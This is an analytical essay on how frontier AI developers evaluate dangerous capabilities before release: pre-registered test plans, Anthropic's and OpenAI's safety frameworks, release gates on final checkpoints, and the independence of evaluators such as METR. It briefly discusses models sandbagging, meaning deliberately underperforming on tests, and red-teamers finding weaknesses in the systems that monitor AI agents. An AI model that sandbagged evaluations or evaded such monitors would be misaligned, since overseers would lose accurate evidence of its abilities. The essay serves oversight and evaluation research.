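| Changes | Each change needs a dated note giving the reason and stating whether anyone had seen results. Once results exist, evaluators may add tests or effort, but may not remove tests or raise thresholds |

Suppose the company has set the launch for 1 June. By that morning, the model has solved three of the tasks in A and found no serious flaws in B. C is incomplete because one specialist lost three of the five days to a software fault. Without a rule, managers would ask whether three more days were likely to change the answer. They could truthfully be told "probably not", as they could at almost every launch. Under the plan, C counts as having reached its threshold, so the company can't launch with the usual protections based on A and B alone. It can wait for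 the specialist to finish, or launch on time with the stronger protections and relax them later if C finds nothing.

This rule makes an unfinished test a problem for the people who want the launch, which gives them a reason to provide evaluators with early access and get broken software fixed. It also tempts the company to promise fewer tests so that all of them finish on time, so someone with no stake in the release date has to review the plan before testing starts. For some risks, the company may have no stronger protections ready and would have to wait or release a weaker model.

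### Anthropic's first plan

Anthropic (2023) came close to such a plan in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. For one risk, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, an appendix listed five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and reached the limit if it passed at least half the tasks.

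If a model reached the limit, the policy required Anthropic to activate the next level of protections or, if they weren't ready, pause training and analyse the risk. If Anthropic concluded the test had been too cautious, it had to build new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training could continue.

Running fewer tries per task would have weakened this test badly. With ten tries per task, a model that succeeds in 10% of its tries has a 65% chance of passing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, which is enough to reach the limit. With three tries per task, its chance of reaching the limit falls to about 13%. Running all the tries would have cost at most about $50,000 in computing per model, so a team that cut them would mainly have saved time.

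The plan was far from complete, though. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially. For biological and cyber risks, it described how it would develop tests but had no tests or limits to publish yet.

### The "affirmative case"

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. They had to show that they had considered the most likely routes to harm, that their tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from it. They also had to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

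According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or set off alarms well below the level of real concern, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

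Critics replied that when a case is written after the results are in, its writers can choose the tests and arguments that support the conclusion they want. The response to the autonomy tests depended on how many tasks the model passed under the 2023 policy, but on whether the case convinced the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy. The critics have a point, although the 2023 plan was incomplete and had never offered much protection outside autonomy.

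Under the 2023 rules, a model's failure on a weak test could count as evidence that it was below the threshold. The 2024 policy was stricter on this point. If staff could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it, so weak evidence was supposed to count against release without stronger protections. This is close to the model plan's rule for unfinished tests, except that the company decides after seeing the results whether the evidence is weak.

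Anthropic's practical objection also applies mainly to tests written into a company-wide policy, which only the board can amend. A plan for a single model needs to last only a few weeks. The evaluation team could write it with the latest tests, have it reviewed and date it shortly before the model arrives. So Anthropic could have kept the affirmative case and still required staff to register which results would defeat it for each model.

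### Three days late

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
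- In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the safety buffer in the policy, under which tests should raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute of a truly dangerous model.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The late evaluations seem harmless. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the company used the three-day delay to improve the tests. The missing elicitation techniques are more troubling, because leaving them out could have lowered the scores. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in its internal report and thought it unlikely that it had missed much. But a plan with a required list of techniques would have exposed the gap before testing began.

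The list also supports making rules precise. Because the policy specified an interval, outsiders know that Anthropic was three days late. Under the 2024 version, the company should "ideally" finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, which would make a violation hard to identify.

### When the testing deadline causes the rush

The three-month interval was a safety measure to stop Anthropic from leaving improvements to its models untested for too long. But it put pressure on evaluators much as a launch date would have, because they could not be thorough without breaking the rule. Anthropic said it extended the interval to six months partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

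A longer interval makes this conflict rarer but doesn't remove it. It would help more to change what happens when tests run late. If lateness is simply a violation, staff will be tempted to cut the tests short. Requiring the company to apply stronger protections until the tests are done would instead let evaluators finish their work while the model stays under control.

An Anthropic rule from July 2026 addresses a similar problem in reporting. Since rewriting its RSP that February, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Under the July rule, each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make thorough reports easier to write, since authors will no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice.

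Setting a coverage date earlier than the publication date leaves a gap. If Anthropic published a report on 31 October with a coverage date of 1 October, it could leave out a model released on 2 October. If the next report came six months later, that model might not appear in one until almost seven months after its release. Anthropic limits the gap by promising a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a periodic report, but the coverage date doesn't help with tests before a launch, because Anthropic doesn't tie Risk Reports to releases.

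The 2026 policy also moves further away from fixed tests. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold. Even the thresholds have been hard to define. The company reworded the one for automated research in April and again in July, and revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It logs each change with a date and a reason, as a good plan requires. But the log doesn't record which test results staff had seen before each change, so readers can't tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

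### Fixed levels, then a judgment

OpenAI fixes more of its evaluation plan in advance. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company runs a set of evaluations before deployment and compares the scores with "pre-determined" performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

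The judgment has a sensible purpose, because a high score on a test meant to rule out a danger calls for a closer look. OpenAI has used its discretion cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. But the framework describes its risk tiers in words and doesn't publish the performance levels, so outsiders can't check whether a judgment overrode them. It also allows judgment to either raise or lower the assessed risk. Under a stricter rule, other evidence could always raise the assessed risk, but could lower it only if the company had named that kind of evidence in the plan.

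### Who has registered a plan?

No major developer appears to have published a full plan for testing a particular model before the tests began. Anthropic's 2023 appendix comes closest. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, an evaluator, has said that it uses pre-registration and that this speeds up its work.

The clearest public example is an uplift study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned novices to work with either language models or only the internet on five laboratory tasks related to building a virus. The researchers registered the trial before the participants started, and registered the statistical plan while the trial was running but before they could see which results belonged to which group. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded.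 The study shows that pre-registration is feasible even for a complicated test of dangerous abilities. However, the trial took eight weeks and no product launch depended on it, so it is weak evidence about whether developers would keep to a plan under a deadline.

### The evidence from medicine

The best evidence on the effects of registration comes from clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

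Registration may explain much of the drop, because researchers who have declared a main outcome can't replace it with one that looks better. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Those trials might have looked like successes if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Researchers may have been running out of effective new heart drugs. Many of the trials were also registered late, since 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, the year the US registry opened. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a 2018 study, compared registered with unregistered trials instead of earlier with later ones. It found favourable results in 31 of 35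 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). Registered trials again had favourable results less often, but the difference was much smaller, and researchers who skip registration may be less careful in other respects.

Registration also fails when nobody enforces it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It accepted any change to the planned outcomes that the researchers had declared, but 58 of the trials had undeclared changes. The papers added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial and correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had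 breached.

The main lesson for AI is that a dated plan works only if someone compares it with the final report. This takes little time. Goldacre's team assessed each trial in one to seven hours. A system card with many tests might take longer, but checking it would still be very little work compared with running the evaluations.

The medical evidence is less helpful on the problem deadlines create. Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, so registration mainly stops them from searching their data until they find one. A developer with a launch date hopes to find nothing, and can get that result by doing less work. Declaring the outcomes in advance wouldn't prevent this. The closest medical safeguard is the planned number of participants, which lets readers see when a trial was too small to detect an effect. An AI plan has to rely on its minimum effort and its rule for unfinished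 tests instead, and there is no comparable evidence yet on how well these work.

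## Should release wait for tests of the final version?

A team can complete its evaluation plan without testing the version of the model that users get, because training often continues during the evaluations and engineers add tools and safeguards until shortly before launch. Under a release gate tied to the final checkpoint, the company can't launch until it has evidence about the version it will ship. That evidence can range from a complete second round of tests to a written argument that the early results still apply.

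### What can change after a test

The most obvious change is further training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Because skills overlap, a late round of post-training meant to improve ordinary programming can also make the model better at finding security flaws.

Tools and extra computing power can raise dangerous ability without any further training. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run programs. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts also help. *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post from noze, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The checkpoint was the same in both cases,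 so a gate has to specify the tools and the amount of computing power that users will get, as well as the checkpoint, and evaluators have to test with at least that much.

New safeguards usually reduce what an ordinary user can get from a model, but they may hide an ability without removing it, so evaluators also test "helpful-only" versions, which answer even harmful requests. Developers make these through separate post-training, so a helpful-only version built from an early checkpoint can miss whatever the model learned later. A strict gate would require developers to build a new one from the final checkpoint, which adds work when the least time is left before release.

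### Four possible gates

Under the strictest gate, the company stops training and repeats every test on the final checkpoint, changing nothing until the tests are done. This adds a full evaluation window after training ends, and more if the plan includes a study with human participants, since the biology trial described above took eight weeks. It also discourages late repairs, as does a testing clock that restarts at every change. Even then, the company learns nothing about abilities its tests don't measure or changes it makes after launch.

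A faster option is to delay release only until the team has repeated a fixed subset of tests on the final version. Before testing starts, the team chooses some automated tests for each risk. It runs them on the early checkpoint and again on the final one, and investigates any rise in scores. The team does slower work, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, on the early checkpoint. Repeating the subset might take hours or days, but it can miss improvements in skills the subset doesn't cover, and small tests give noisy results.

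Unexplained drops in scores deserve attention too, since a model may have started refusing or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic manually checked cases where scores had dropped a lot between earlier and later checkpoints. It also had another model grade 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Researchers reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging.

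Alternatively, the company can list the changes that trigger new tests, such as any further training on code, a new tool, or a doubling of the reasoning limit. A launch with no listed change needs no new tests, but the team has to know in advance which changes matter. Engineers can't tell whether they have caused "a material increase in capability" until someone tests the model, so the list has to name changes they can identify without testing, such as further training.

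Under the most lenient gate, the company relies on the early results plus a stated safety margin. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 12% of the 200 tasks in a test. Its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. If previous models gained at most 8 percentage points between a similar checkpoint and release, the team would plan for 25%. That would be acceptable if the alarm level were 40%, but not if it were 20%. This gate takes almost no time, though a wide margin will sometimes force the company to put strong protections on a harmless model. The margin is also a forecast based on past models, so a new training method can invalidate it.

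### How much a quick repeat can show

Suppose the early checkpoint solves 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%, and the final one solves 30, or 15%. The team could compare the final score directly with the alarm level, but it also needs to know whether the model has changed much since the early checkpoint, because the red-teaming and the uplift study used the earlier version.

The observed rise is 3 percentage points. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

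(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of tasks each checkpoint attempts. This gives 3 ± 6.7 points, or about −4 to +10. The model may have become slightly worse, or its success rate may have nearly doubled. A manager who hears that there was "no statistically significant difference" could easily take it to mean that nothing has changed.

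A larger test narrows the interval, but slowly: it takes four times as many tasks to halve the width. A paired analysis can do as much with the same tasks. It counts the tasks that only one of the two checkpoints solved and ignores those on which they agree. If *b* is the number that only the final checkpoint solved and *c* the number that only the early one solved, the interval becomes approximately

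(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*.

| Test | Solved only by final / only by early | 95% interval for the rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, separate samples | Not used | −3.7 to +9.7 |
| 800 tasks, separate samples | Not used | −0.3 to +6.3 |
| 200 tasks, paired, checkpoints often disagree | 20 / 14 | −2.7 to +8.7 |
| 200 tasks, paired, checkpoints mostly agree | 8 / 2 | −0.1 to +6.1 |
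| 800 tasks, paired, checkpoints mostly agree | 32 / 8 | +1.5 to +4.5 |

All five rows have the same success rates, 12% and 15%. (The formula is rough when the checkpoints disagree on only ten tasks.) Suppose the evaluation plan tolerates a rise of up to 5 percentage points. Only the last test shows that the rise is real and within the limit. The other tests don't settle whether it is within the limit, so under a strict gate the team would have to test further or assume that it isn't. Pairing also gives evaluators a short list of newly solved tasks whose transcripts they can read.

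Repeated attempts at the same tasks show more precisely how the two checkpoints differ on those tasks, but reveal little about other tasks an attacker might try. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) notes that its confidence intervals can be too narrow because they reflect the randomness between attempts but not all the variation between problems. The problem is worst with few attempts and success rates near 0% or 100%. Many tests of dangerous abilities produce rates near zero, at least until a model begins to acquire the ability.

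### What developers have tested

OpenAI repeated a subset of its tests on the final version of GPT-4.5. It ran automated tests during training, on early post-trained checkpoints and on the launched model, while METR tested an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI also shared some of its results with METR, whose quick experiments seemed to agree with them. The difference between versions probably mattered little, because GPT-4.5 solved only 2% of professional-level hacking challenges even with 12 attempts per task, and it did worse than o1 on most of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests.

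The GPT-4.5 system card also warns, in its section on METR's work, that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, and that robust assurances may require tests during development as well. This is a good reason to test early, but not a reason to skip repeating the tests on the final version.

Outside evaluators have often had to work with early versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards. Microsoft's red team tested several checkpoints of the same model, according to miclchen. The UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo had two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had two of GPT-5.5. A second checkpoint helps only if evaluators have time to compare it with the first.

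METR dealt with the problem differently for GPT-5. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes that evaluation as an assessment of the risk from "a new model, or near-future models". A conclusion that allows for somewhat stronger successors should still hold if the model changes modestly before launch. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which increased its confidence that the measurements weren't misleading.

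Testing an unreleased version can also make the results harder to publish. OpenAI's post includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt exempts results from confidentiality if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but results from versions that never became public still need its written approval. An evaluator who found a worrying difference between an early checkpoint and the released model might therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the checkpoint's results.

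In 2025, critics objected that OpenAI had tested earlier checkpoints of its models instead of the final versions. The Decoder reported OpenAI's answer that the two were nearly identical. That may have been true of those models, but two versions can be nearly identical in ordinary use and still differ on a rare dangerous task. OpenAI could support its answer by publishing results from the same tests on both versions and a list of what changed between them. METR's access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was an improvement because it reduced the need for such assurances.

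Early tests can give a developer time to prepare protections, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework, in an unreleased model. When OpenAI released the model as Astra in September, its *Safety overview* stated that Astra met the threshold. The firmer conclusion could reflect further training or just more evidence. If an early checkpoint has a dangerous ability, the final one probably has it too, but the absence of an ability in an early checkpoint is much weaker evidence that the final one lacks it.

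Early tests are also necessary because a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment "across all stages of the training process". A company that ran its first cyber tests on the final checkpoint would learn too late that it should have trained the model under tighter security.

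As noze points out, Astra's highest cyber scores came from a version without the safeguards that OpenAI put on the released one. In this case, testing that version was more cautious than testing the released one.

Anthropic's recent system cards rely on comparisons between whole models. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic also tested both new models. But two models can differ in more ways than two checkpoints of the same model, and a model that is no better overall can still be better at one dangerous task. Such comparisons are most convincing when they cover each risk separately.

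### What the rules require at launch

The EU Code, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's RSP all call for evidence about the models a company releases, but their rules on assessment don't specify which checkpoint the company must test.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market" (Measure 1.2). They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Results from an early checkpoint can therefore be enough if the company can justify its margin, though the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The company must also report to the EU's AI Office how scores compare across versions of the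 model, which should let the regulator see a gap between versions that isn't visible to the public.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that its evaluations are meant to approximate what an attacker could extract from "the deployment candidate model", and that every covered model goes through its automated tests before deployment. A candidate can still change after those tests, and the framework's sections on testing set no limit on how much it may change before OpenAI has to run them again.

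Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to include evaluation results for each model they cover, but its rules for those reports don't mention checkpoints. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included the older condition that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it didn't put a number on that safety margin.

### What the rules require for updates

The Code is strictest about updates. Under Measure 7.6, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, the new assessment and the updated report "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, additional tools and more computing power for reasoning. On a natural reading, the rule also covers training between the first assessment and the launch. Its weakness is that the company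 itself decides whether a change is material.

Quick tests could inform that decision. Under the Code, signatories "will" run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may from time to time" run them, such as when it releases an updated model. That wording would let OpenAI skip a test that could reveal a material change, but as a company following the Code, it would still have to meet the Code's stronger requirement.

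The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. It covers small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the company has to test an update to know whether it qualifies. OpenAI also writes that models it has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase. (Distilling trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantizing stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.) This is reasonable for quantizing, which seldom adds skills, but less so for fine-tuning, which evaluators use because it can bring out abilities that other methods miss.

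The framework is clearer about changes outside the model. It covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new features or permission to fine-tune it, if they make the earlier reports no longer applicable. In September 2026 OpenAI released "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and added an appendix about them to the model's system card. A rule that applied only to new checkpoints would not have covered this release.

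Anthropic promises a separate analysis for each "significantly more capable" model, but doesn't make clear whether giving an existing model a new tool or a higher reasoning limit would count as deploying a new one. It also doesn't require a particular test to establish whether a model has improved that much.

Running a fixed subset of automated tests on every update would close much of this gap with little extra work. Developers should compare the results with those of a fully evaluated version, as in the Code's exception for similarly safe models. If each update were compared only with the previous one, five updates that each added 3 points could raise the model's score in the 200-task example from 12% to 27% without any of them exceeding a 5-point tolerance.

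## Does separating evaluators from product teams protect their work?

Even with evaluation windows, plans and release gates, evaluators still have to decide whether to spend another day on an odd score, whether to count a failed run, and whether an update has changed a model enough to need new tests. If they report to the manager who promised the launch date, pressure to meet that date can influence all of these decisions without anyone giving an order.

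Companies often respond by making evaluators "independent", but a separately named team can still depend on the product organization for money, computers and promotions. Independence is easier to judge with six factual questions. Who hires, pays and promotes the evaluators? Who sets their schedule? Who controls their computing budget and access to the model? Who do they report to? Do they own shares in the company? May they publish what they find?

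The table gives typical answers for four arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| | Inside the research or product organization | Separate internal team | External evaluators under contract | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, pay and promotion | Managers responsible for the model | Other managers in the same company | Their own organization, though the developer may be a paying client | Their own organization |
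| Schedule | The launch team | Often still the launch date | The developer, which decides when access starts and ends | Partly the evaluators, within an agreed term |
| Computing and model access | Easy, through their own managers | Company executives, who also serve product teams | The developer, usually for one model at a time | The developer, with broader access |
| Reporting line | Head of research or product | An executive with no launch to deliver, or the board | Their own managers | Their own managers |
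| Company shares | Usually | Usually | Usually not | Usually not |
| Publication | Through the company | Through the company | Often only with the company's approval | Yes, with some redactions |

Moving evaluators into a separate internal team gives them some protection, because the launch manager no longer controls their pay. But they still work for the company, usually own its shares and need its permission to publish. The disappointment of colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch may be harder to ignore than the effect of a delay on their shares. An evaluator with $1 million in shares loses $10,000 if a delay takes 1% off the company's value, and could lose far more if the company released a model that caused a disaster.

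None of the four arrangements guarantees enough time. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body independent of Anthropic, yet it had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Independent evaluators are freer to complain about a short window, but they need a separate rule to get more time.

### What separation costs

The people who train a model know best how to get good work out of it, including which tools it learned to use, how long it should reason and which prompts suit it. Evaluators who lose daily contact with the training team may get less out of the model than a determined attacker would.

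Separating evaluators from product teams can make evaluations worse if the evaluators are then left to work out the model alone. Evaluators must find a dangerous ability and then report it without playing it down. In an invented example, evaluators inside the product organization find the ability 90% of the time but play down 30% of their findings because of the launch, so they report it accurately 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). Outside evaluators play down only 5% of their findings, but weak elicitation means they find the ability only half the time, so they report it accurately about 48% of the time (0.5 × 0.95). They would need to find it 66% of the time to match the insiders. If the developer's engineers helped them find it 85% of the time, they would report it accurately 81% of the time.

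Product engineers can give the evaluators their best scaffolds, prompts and settings, and the evaluators would choose the tests, run them and interpret the results on their own. To check whether the engineers shared their best methods, evaluators can run a public benchmark on which the company has advertised a score. If the evaluators' score is much lower, their elicitation is probably too weak to support a reassuring result on the dangerous tasks.

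### Where the companies put their evaluators

Google DeepMind's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 distinguishes development evaluations, which the model's builders run to improve it, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model development team runs at the end of major training stages. The builders don't see the assurance test sets and get only high-level findings, so they can't tune the model to the tests. The assurance group still belongs to the same company, however. In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its general research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. Such a move makes it easier to share knowledge about elicitation but exposes staff to more launch pressure.

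The Frontier Red Team has done much of Anthropic's testing for severe risks. In 2025 the team was part of the policy organization, outside research and product. In March 2026 Anthropic moved it into the new Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark.

OpenAI has reorganized more often. It dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. A third team, the preparedness team, ran most of the capability evaluations. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to another role in 2025, and OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the work in February 2026.

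These moves don't show that any particular evaluation suffered. But the preparedness team had at least three heads in less than two and a half years, and a new head may find it harder than an established one to ask for a delay. One year's organization chart is also weak evidence of who will report to whom at the next launch.

### "Separate internal reviewers"

Internal separation can also apply to the people who check the evaluators' conclusions. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own subject experts draft each Risk Report. "Separate internal reviewers" then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. After approval, it also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,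 which elects some of the board's members and has no financial stake in Anthropic.

The last step gives the reviewers some protection, because executives who overrule a serious criticism know that the board will see it. However, the policy doesn't define "separate". As long as reviewers did not write the report, they could work in another division or alongside the people who did.

Anthropic's later wording refers instead to soliciting internal feedback. Read literally, this is a weaker requirement, since an author's close colleague can give feedback without being meaningfully separate from the work. The new wording doesn't establish that Anthropic changed its practice, but it gives outsiders less to check when they assess compliance. A company that wanted to keep the stronger promise could state which teams may not supply reviewers.

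### Rules for choosing outsiders

Anthropic's February 2026 rules for external reviewers are much more specific. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Their income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and the managers above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers also must not have family or romantic ties to anyone at Anthropic or live with them.

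Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may criticize its reasoning and Anthropic's redactions. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The promise has two main limits. First, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, in consultation with the board and the Trust, and it must obtain a full review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Second, the reviews can improve the next assessment but come too late to slow a hurried release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, by which time the executives have already approved it. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of part of the February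 2026 report on 8 May, and reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

METR shows how far an evaluator can meet these conditions. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026, so it doesn't need any one company's fees. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates and can't do most of its assessments without their cooperation.

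That dependence has affected METR's work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact information about themselves. Any participant could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left because it disliked the findings.

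METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller judgments. It set a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and its candour is a good reason to trust them. Still, a financial conflict-of-interest rule doesn't cover small concessions like these.

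### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

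Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and reported early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, gives many of the terms for METR:

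- Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
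- METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified.

This kind of access has proved useful in shorter exercises. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI that autumn, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. Both exercises suggest that a few skilled people with inside access can find problems that a company's own staff have missed, although neither was a capability evaluation.

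Publication has been harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories described in October. METR could disclose how much was missing and list much of what it couldn't discuss, so readers know that the public evidence is incomplete, but they have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

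Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had granted. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would exclude partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building.

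The October terms partly address this criticism, because an evaluator who can publish without approval has some power even if the company can end the arrangement. Ending it after a critical report would embarrass the company. But Gyges is right that banking differs, because the law supports bank supervisors and a bank can't remove them. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Such legislation could remove this weakness if it made access compulsory.

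Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could ease the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and the two companies announced a commercial partnership around Claude in December 2025, so Accenture would have an interest in Anthropic's success even if it owned no Anthropic shares. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

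### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the access was much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

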